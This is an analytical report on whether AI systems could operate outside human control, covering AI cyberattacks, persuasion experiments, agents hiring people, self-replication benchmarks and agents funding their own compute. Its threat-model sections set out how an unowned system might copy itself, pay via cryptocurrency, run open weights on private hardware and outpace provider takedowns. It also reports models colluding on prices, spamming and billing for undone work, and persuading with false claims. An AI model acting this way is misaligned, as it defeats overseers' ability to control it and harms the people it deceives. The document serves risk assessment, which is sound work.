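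This helps only an attacker who doesn't mind which network it gets into. An intelligence service that wants one company's vaccine research still has to get through that company's defences. A criminal gang looking for a ransom can take whichever victim is weakest, and so could an AI system looking for processors or money. Assuming that the attempts are independent is also generous to the attacker, because a defender who catches one agent can warn the other 29 organisations.

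Defenders can use the same cheap labour, and they have the advantage of knowing their own networks and being able to look for weaknesses without hiding. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to run a test like Zero Energy on a copy of its own systems, then fix whatever the agent finds. Software makers already work this way on a large scale. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, notes that large technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month.

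A fix protects only those who install it, however, and installation is still slow. A hospital can't restart its scanners whenever an update arrives, and someone has to check that the update doesn't break them. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker's agent can crash a machine and move on, but a defender who lets an agent change live systems risks an outage like Amazon's.

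Cheap AI labour can add to defenders' work. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used piece of free software, stopped offering rewards for reporting flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

Experts disagree about how bad the next few years will be for cybersecurity. In March, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported three well-known security leaders' view that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In September, experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) replied that organisations can largely control the risk with established security measures. Both views can be right if the measures work but many organisations don't use them.

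Real attacks so far support that reading. In late September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models.

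For the next year or two, AI probably favours attackers, mainly against organisations that neglect basic security. Well-run organisations may still be able to defend themselves, but the Zero Energy result, a week after the NCSC's November warning, gave them less reason for comfort. The models got through that network even though it followed many of the recommended practices. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reconsider their risks. The range had no one to respond to the attack in the way the water facility did, so the ability to notice and react may now matter more than a hardened network alone.

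Defenders may not have long to prepare. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so with the same lag, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurement may not hold for the larger jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview, and the delay could be longer. Once such a model is released, anyone with enough hardware could run it without its safeguards, and no company could end a campaign by banning accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025.

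## Persuading and recruiting people

An AI system without a body needs people to sign leases, carry servers and vote on town councils, even if it can break into a company's network. Employees also decide who gets into buildings and accounts. A system that operates openly for months also needs political tolerance, because voters and officials could demand its shutdown.

Getting this help takes several abilities, and an agent may have some without the others. If an agent wants a warehouse manager to house some equipment, it may first have to convince her that the arrangement is a good idea. She could agree and still never clear a room, so the agent also has to get her to act despite the inconvenience. If the equipment is to stay for a year, the agent has to keep her trust when her employer starts asking questions. If the job also needs an electrician and a night guard, the agent has to organise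 a group that will work together.

Researchers have tested changes of opinion in thousands of people and have good evidence on small acts such as signing a petition. They have much less evidence on lasting trust, and the evidence on organising groups comes mainly from public demonstrations.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which it was. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each persuader moved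 people's ratings than the control conversation did.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

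The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Those who returned gained about one point, which could be due to chance.

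The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

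The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say quickly, and it might be smaller in a phone call, where it couldn't deliver 300 words in a second. But even the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and an operator could run thousands of copies at once.

### From agreeing to acting

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is much more certain.

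Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

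Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An agent looking for helpers would probably do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents.

These acts required very little of people. A signature takes a minute, and the £1 was a bonus that participants had only just received. The warehouse manager could lose her job, and neither study tested whether an AI can persuade people to take risks like that.

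### Trust over a week

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested a scam called romance baiting, in which a fraudster builds affection before asking for anything. Participants chatted with either an AI or a human partner and came to trust the AI more. When their partner asked them to download and try an app, 46% of those with an AI partner did so, compared with 18% of those with a human one. Some participants briefly doubted that the AI was a person, partly because it knew so much. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, adds that the conversations ran for a week and that popular safety filters caught none of them.

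A week-long study can show that an AI can build rapport as well as win arguments, but not whether the trust would survive a broken promise or a warning from a friend. Trying an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether AI persuasion could do far more over two months than the 13-point shift possible in a quarter of an hour. The researchers built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot,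 and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect could be zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive three-question measure detected a small effect. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect growing over time.

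The covert group was persuaded less partly because many people in it never received the argument. After five weeks, only a third had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still had not encountered it by the end. But even among people who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

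Some users noticed even this. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less during the trial, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

### What people agree to

An AI can make dozens of claims to people who agree to discuss a subject for 14 minutes, but a chatbot that hides its argument in a conversation about holiday plans can fit in only a sentence or two. If it raised the subject more often, more users would notice. This trade-off between attention and secrecy explains much of the large difference in results between the two sets of experiments.

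However, people can agree to a conversation without knowing who they are talking to or what that party wants. Participants in the debate experiments were not told whether they were talking to an AI, and those in the romance-baiting study did not know their partner's purpose. Velez and colleagues tested an argument hidden in an assistant that people were using for something else. Their result is reassuring about a company that might quietly slant its chatbot, but we can infer little from it about an impostor who openly asks for a favour under a false name.

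An AI system with no company behind it would be more like the impostor. It would have no popular chatbot whose answers it could slant, so it would have to approach strangers.

### Reaching people and keeping them persuaded

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about hearing the message. Outside experiments, people ignore strangers, and many platforms make new users verify who they are. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If one person in 20 agreed to the open conversation about basic income, and it moved them by 21 points, the average shift across everyone approached would be about one point, no more than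 eight weeks of hints achieved.

Low response rates are a smaller problem for recruiting than for winning an election, because a recruiter needs only a few people. If one stranger in a thousand were willing to help, 100,000 messages would reach 100 helpers. But they would also reach 99,900 other people, any of whom could report the sender, so an agent that needs to stay hidden can't recruit this way for long.

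Persuaders in these experiments also faced no competing persuaders. In a political campaign, opponents can use the same models, and they have good reason to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue. Whether to tolerate an AI system that nobody controls would probably become a divisive issue very quickly.

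Most of the effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

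Another experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to three weeks but could not make them more confident. Being unable to strengthen people's views would seriously handicap a system that needs loyal supporters, but would matter less for one that only needs officials to hesitate before switching it off.

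The fading of a persuasive effect doesn't matter when an agent needs something only once, since a signature remains valid after the signer loses enthusiasm. Political tolerance has to last, so an agent would need to keep persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Agents that hire people

An agent that can pay for help has much less need to persuade people. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that Luna decided the shop needed staff, advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed 20 applicants by phone and offered several of them jobs. The founders only watched. Luna's standards varied a lot. It made some offers after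 about three minutes and turned down well-qualified people, in some cases because they had no retail experience.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the AI agent Luna hired two people, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company's founders also signed the lease, and Moneywise reports that its staff still approve large purchases. An agent with no owner would have to find someone else to serve as the legal employer and take responsibility for the workers, or keep to work that needs no formal employment.

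One obvious way for an agent to recruit people is to pay them for small one-off jobs. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents search for people, post tasks and pay workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the site has more than 776,000 sign-ups by its own count, and that an agent there usually works for a company or a developer. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

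The site is much less active than its sign-ups suggest. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the first weeks and found that about a third had come through channels meant for software. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and requesters had filled at most a few per cent of them. In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks. Of these, 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and they came from only 20 display names.

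Neither count shows how many agents were hiring people on their own initiative. A person can post through a software channel, and YeckehZaare warns that the labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task.

Most of this, such as delivering beer for an agent, is ordinary paid work, even if some of it is odd. It becomes manipulation when the requester hides something that would have changed the worker's mind, such as who is paying or what the task is for. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about one listing in six to be a security concern, including some requests for help with fraud or impersonation. People had posted some of these by hand. The site listed nearly all requesters as human, including every one that had used a software channel, so workers had no reliable way to check whether a requester was human.

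Luna's interviews fall somewhere in between. Luna admitted to being an AI when applicants asked directly, but didn't always say so unprompted. The job and the shop were real, so applicants could have been mistaken only about the interviewer.

### Getting a group together

The AI Village is a public project in which agents built on several companies' models work together towards a goal. In 2025 its agents tried to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They spent 33 days on this and at one point relied on a list of 93 email addresses they had made up, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came. Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the event for the agents, received the slides and a broken QR code 22 minutes before she was due at the park.

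A year later, newer agents had five days to organise another event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, an AI-written summary that may contain mistakes, describes a much smoother operation. The agents planned the evening, built interactive web pages for the guests and caught a wrong street number before it appeared on every flyer. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, set up the room and prompted the agents when they missed their cues. AI Digest's newsletter helped spread the invitation. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did.

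The agents had clearly become better planners, but they still depended on a person for the venue and on an existing newsletter for part of the audience. An evening party is also easy to organise, since guests don't have to trust one another or come back the next week. A group that kept an AI system running for months would have to do both, possibly while the authorities were looking for it.

There is little evidence that an agent could influence people for months without direction. The chatbot in the basic income experiment argued for eight weeks, but researchers wrote its instructions and paid people to keep talking to it. Andon Labs gave Luna its goal, shop and budget, and AI Digest told its agents to organise an event. So far, agents have most clearly succeeded in getting people to help by paying them, and Luna's money came from its owner.

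## Obtaining money, computing power and a lasting presence

An AI agent works only while a computer is running its model, and normally an owner makes sure this continues. If Andon Labs stopped paying the bills for its agent Luna, Luna would stop running before Luna's shop had to close. A landlord usually waits a while for late rent, but a company that runs AI models can stop processing requests the day a payment fails.

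A system without a willing owner would have to keep itself running. It would need a copy of a model's weights or access to somebody else's copy, processors powerful enough to run the model, and an income to pay for them. It would also need accounts with banks, cloud companies and online marketplaces. To recover when machines fail or companies close its accounts, it would need something to restart the program, and the notes, passwords and money it relies on would have to survive.

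In 2024 METR described how a system might meet all these needs, in a scenario it called "rogue replication". AI agents outside human control would make money, spend it on computing power and run more copies of themselves, which would then make more money. Autonomous replication is the part of this cycle in which an AI system sets up and pays for more running copies of itself without human help.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to such a system into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or account. At the third, it can set itself up elsewhere, so no single shutdown ends it. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods as markets and rules change. They think the fourth level is possible in the near term. Published tests mostly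 place today's agents at the first level.

### Tests of self-copying

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, breaks replication into stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping it running there. Its 20 tests are simplified versions of real actions, such as passing a bank's identity check or buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

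A model would have to complete the stages one after another, so this does not give it a 60% chance of replicating. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6^4, or about 13%. AISI found the models best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that describes an earlier round of tests, names identity checks as a particular difficulty.

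Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, gave eight models five tasks. The easiest was copying a program into the current folder, and harder ones included scheduling a program to restart at set times and copying one into a neighbouring container, a sealed-off section of the same test system. The models succeeded in 26 of 40 cases. *SOCK* grades replication and persistence from 0 to 5, but its tasks stop at level 2 on both scales, so the results don't show whether any model could go further. GPT-5 passed only two tasks while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, which suggests that the scores reflect quirks of the set-up as well as ability.

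Several of these models run only on their developers' servers, so they copied only the small program around the model. Such a copy works only while someone pays the developer to run the model. The benchmark leaves out buying computing power because access to money is hard to simulate, although Raizada and colleagues consider it central to the higher levels.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", its weakest grade. The rating was based on two studies. In one, by Pan and colleagues, models created working copies of themselves. The other, RepliBench, suggested that models still fell short of autonomous replication. Neither showed a system replicating over a sustained period against realistic obstacles.

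That rating covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since reported controlled tests in which models broke into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there, a stage where the 2025 models were weak. The tests did not require the copies to earn money for their own upkeep or to last for weeks while people tried to remove them. The most realistic test of those steps would involve releasing a self-copying system onto the internet, and Uuk and colleagues accept that responsible research may be unable to provide better evidence.

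### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Earning money is easier to test safely. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are simple tasks, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens, and early models strayed from the task. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of Andon Labs' work, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after becoming convinced that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the test's human baseline.

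A harder version followed, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

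In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it.

Serving real customers proved harder. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Andon Labs install a real vending machine in its office, run by a Claude model. The first phase lost money. Claude gave products away, turned down good deals and at one point behaved as if it had a body. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that results improved in a second phase, but this phase introduced a newer model and new instructions, tools and roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. According to technews, the best models could run the machine at a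 profit by the end of 2025.

An office vending machine has few costs and mostly friendly customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters set out to manipulate a similar machine and talked the AI into giving away its entire stock. A system that had to fund itself from its own earnings would constantly meet people trying to manipulate it, and would have no owner to replace the stock it lost.

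Luna's shop in San Francisco and a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona also have rent and wages to pay, and both were losing money in September 2026. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) repeats a report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Such memory lapses do little harm when a person is there to remind the agent.

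*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Mona would therefore struggle to cover its own costs even if the rent, staff and coffee were free.

### Fifteen companies and twelve sales

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began letting models choose their own line of business. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help. Every company had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

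All 15 companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 per company, without selling anything. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, for $698, and lost an average of $203 per company.

According to the company pages in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one company, which offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Claude's five companies lost about $1,010 in total, so they must have spent roughly $1,700 to bring in $698.

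Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and most human founders would also have lost money by then. But the experiment was easier in other ways. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, which an ownerless system would have to obtain itself. The losses also seem to leave out most of the cost of running the models. Advertising accounted for $65 of Astra's average $89 loss, and the remaining $24 would pay for only about two hours of GPT-6.2 Astra at its hourly cost on the Zero Energy cyber range.

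Dropping the rules did not help in an earlier trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431, mostly for work that nobody had done. They earned nothing, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid. One agent's email providers blocked it, and one spam recipient complained publicly. Most of the agents also chose to sleep most of the time, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row.

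An agent may have better prospects selling finished work than starting a shop. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which means it can do a good deal of work that clients would accept, though the test supplies the client and the brief. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Given what models can now do in cyber operations, an agent could also make money through theft and fraud, but no public test has measured how much it could steal and keep.

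### How many copies an income supports

The number of copies a system can keep running is

N = daily income / daily cost per copy

An income of $100 million a year is about $274,000 a day, enough to run about 5,500 copies at $50 a day each. The cost per copy depends heavily on the model and its workload. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, or $262 for a full day. Qu and colleagues mention a system from the Chinese company MiniMax that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 on inference, or $133 per agent per day, even though its agents slept for much of the time.

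| Basis for the cost | Cost per copy per day | Copies that $100 million a year supports | What each copy must earn in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's model at $1 an hour | $24 | 11,400 | $8,800 |
| The illustration above | $50 | 5,500 | $18,300 |
| Bottleneck Labs' agents | $133 | 2,060 | $48,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra working nonstop | $262 | 1,050 | $95,600 |

The last column matters more than the number of copies. If a copy earns more each day than it costs to run, it pays for itself and the surplus can fund more copies. Adding copies that earn less than they cost only increases the losses. The blog-writing agent earned about $29 a day, just enough to cover a model costing $24 a day. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have lost more than $230 a day.

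Qu and colleagues write the same condition with the costs spelled out:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are for inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and work redone after a failure. Retries are easy to overlook. If an agent sells one project for every 2.4 it attempts, which is roughly what Fable 5.2's score would imply, each sale has to cover the cost of 2.4 attempts.

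Using a cheaper model would not necessarily solve the problem, because the models that cost least to run generally earn less too. Earning $100 million a year is also an ambitious assumption. At $200 per project, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, the system would need about 1,370 accepted projects a day. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would also send unacceptable work to more than 1,900 clients a day, which it could hardly do for long without attracting attention. Demand is limited too, so thousands of copies offering the same service would drive down its price.

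### Buying inference or holding the weights

An agent's harness is a small program that can run on a cheap computer, but the model needs far more powerful hardware. A system can either buy inference, sending text to a company that runs the model and paying for each reply, or run its own copy of the model's weights on processors that it rents or controls.

Buying inference is simpler and gives access to the strongest models, whose developers don't release the weights. But an unauthorised system would have to send every step of its work through the seller. The seller could read the text, track usage, see who was paying and close the account.

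Bollinger and colleagues therefore call inference the most reliable structural point for detecting an AI system outside human control. The few providers that run the most capable models could together see most of what such systems do. The researchers based their study on 14 interviews with specialists, and they acknowledge that nobody has tried their methods on a real case because there are no confirmed cases.

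Most of the companies that can see this traffic are not looking for AI systems out of control, and outsiders can see very little without their help. A provider also has to recognise the customer as a problem. Anthropic took ten days to find and ban the accounts behind the 2025 spying campaign, even though those accounts were breaking into other people's networks. An agent that did ordinary work, such as translating manuals, and paid its bills on time would give a provider much less reason to investigate.

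An agent already inside an AI company might need neither money nor an account, because the model weights and processors are already there. METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that agents used inside these companies had both the skill and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that nobody knows is running. Such a deployment would depend on the company's electricity, though, and the company could end it by switching off the machines once somebody noticed.

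### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a system built on one does not need to steal weights or satisfy the developer's terms. The developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor what it does. A company that rents out the processors may still see who is paying and how heavily the processors are used, but it may not see the text the model reads and writes. If the system runs on private hardware, no rental company can observe even this much. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can detect less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

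In exchange, the system has to use a weaker model. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models in 2025 at four months on a general index and up to eight months on METR's long tasks. The larger figure is probably more relevant here, since a system on its own has to keep working for weeks. On Vending-Bench 2, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came sixth. With a lag of eight months, though, a downloadable model could probably run a profitable business within a year of when a closed model first does.

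Hardware is a harder limit to overcome. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a thousand gigabytes of memory. Holding one copy would require about ten processors with 100 gigabytes each, which are mostly found in data centres. Smaller models fit on a home computer, but they are much less capable, and the tests above suggest that even the strongest models have trouble earning enough to support themselves.

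### Whether it would be easy to starve

Sceptics find this dependence on data centres reassuring because data centres belong to known companies, use large amounts of electricity and charge their customers. They argue that a runaway system would stop if those companies refused to serve it, however much money it had. Qu and colleagues make the same point about their second level, where an agent with plenty of money still stops running if its only host fails.

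Savings would not keep an AI running for long either. A single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra working nonstop would use up $1,000 in less than four days. The 1,050 copies in the table would need $8.2 million to run for a month without income.

The reply is that a system might not depend on any one company. Qu and colleagues argue that it could last if it started new copies faster than people shut old ones down:

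λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Some sellers of inference and cloud computing already accept cryptocurrency, which a program can hold without a bank. To shut such a program out, providers in different countries would have to agree on whom to cut off, and they would be wary of closing the accounts of legitimate customers whose agents behaved similarly.

Replacing lost copies is still demanding. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, each under its own account, and providers find and close 5% of the accounts every day. The system would have to open 50 new accounts a day to stay the same size. Each account would have to pass the provider's checks, and each new copy would have to earn back its setup cost. At that rate a copy would last 20 days on average, so a business that takes a month to become profitable would be too slow.

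On present evidence, the sceptics are right about a system without human backers. It would have to earn more than it costs to run while providers were trying to cut it off. No agent has earned more than it cost in the real-business tests since the office vending machine. The sceptics' argument is weaker if providers aren't looking for such systems, and it will weaken further if inference gets cheaper faster than agents' earnings fall.

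An AI system could fund itself more easily with a person's help, because an owner can supply the accounts and cover the early losses. Qu and colleagues expect that the first self-funding agents will probably share their income with the developers who launch them. Those developers would have a reason to keep the system running, but investigators could also look for whoever received the payments.

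## How the capabilities combine, and where developers set thresholds

An AI system needs several abilities at once to act for months without direction. For example, a system that can pay for its own processors still fails if it loses track of its goal in the second week. Its prospects therefore depend on both how strong each ability is and how the abilities work together.

### A chain of five needs

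Suppose a system without an owner has to do five things: keep pursuing its goal, obtain processors, earn enough to pay for them, get people to do what it can't do itself, and survive attempts to shut it down. If failing at any one of these ends the whole effort, and the five are independent, its overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance of meeting one need. P is 33% if every p is 0.8, and 77% if every p is 0.95. If four are 0.95 but the chance of earning enough money is 0.2, P falls to 16%.

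In the last case, perfecting the four strong abilities would raise P only to 20%, while improving the weak one to 0.95 would raise P to 77%. A new record in hacking may therefore do little for such a system, while a less striking improvement in running a business could matter a great deal.

The multiplication also makes steady progress look sudden. The table shows what happens as the chance of meeting each need rises in equal steps.

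| Chance of meeting each need | Chance of meeting all five | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |

If each step took four months, P would rise from 3% to 17% in the first eight months and from 17% to 59% in the next eight. Someone who counted only complete successes would see very few for most of a year and then many, even though no single ability had improved suddenly.

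A system's abilities are unlikely to be independent. A model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others, and one bad set of notes can ruin both a system's accounts and its dealings with its helpers. If the five needs were always met or missed together, a system with a 0.8 chance of meeting each would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 33% if they were independent. But the needs can also conflict. Sending thousands of sales messages may bring in money while making the sender easier to find and shut down. In the worst case, where each need goes unmet in a different fifth of the runs, the same system would never succeed.

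An operator could improve the odds of success by starting many copies, as an attacker can by trying many networks. But copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, and each failure may alert the people trying to stop the rest.

### When one ability can replace another

The chain model assumes that a system has only one way to meet each need, which is often false. Suppose an agent needs access to a company's servers. It has a 0.2 chance of hacking in and a 0.6 chance of persuading an employee to let it in. If the two attempts are independent, it fails only when both fail, so its chance of getting access is

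1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.6) = 0.68

If it has a 95% chance of meeting each of the four other needs, its overall chance of success is 55%, compared with 16% if it could only hack. In practice, a failed first attempt would probably make the second harder, since staff who have just dealt with a break-in are likely to be suspicious of a stranger asking for a password.

Money can replace more abilities than anything else, because it buys labour. An agent can pay a courier if it can't talk a stranger into collecting a server, or hire an engineer if it can't design a circuit board. Current agents mostly lose money in business, so without a backer they lack both an income and the main substitute for whatever else they can't do. In the five-need example, an owner who pays the bills removes the one need the agent had only a 0.2 chance of meeting, which raises P from 16% to 81%.

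There isn't a single threshold. A system whose owner pays for it could cross a threshold well before a system with no backer, which needs the most abilities. An agent inside an AI company already has access to processors and model weights but would have to get past the company's monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which combination of abilities, or what level of them, loss of control would require.

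### What the International AI Safety Report concluded in February

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, for several reasons, that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Later evidence has affected some of those reasons much more than others.

| Ground in February 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents reliably fail on longer tasks | Out of date for verifiable tasks, where leading models have a time horizon of about a work week |
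| Agents lose track of their progress | Weaker: dozens of agents kept the Fermat project on course for 11 days with a shared record, but the shop agent Luna forgot a policy it had written |
| Agents often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles | Weaker: models broke into a hardened practice network with no guidance beyond an objective |
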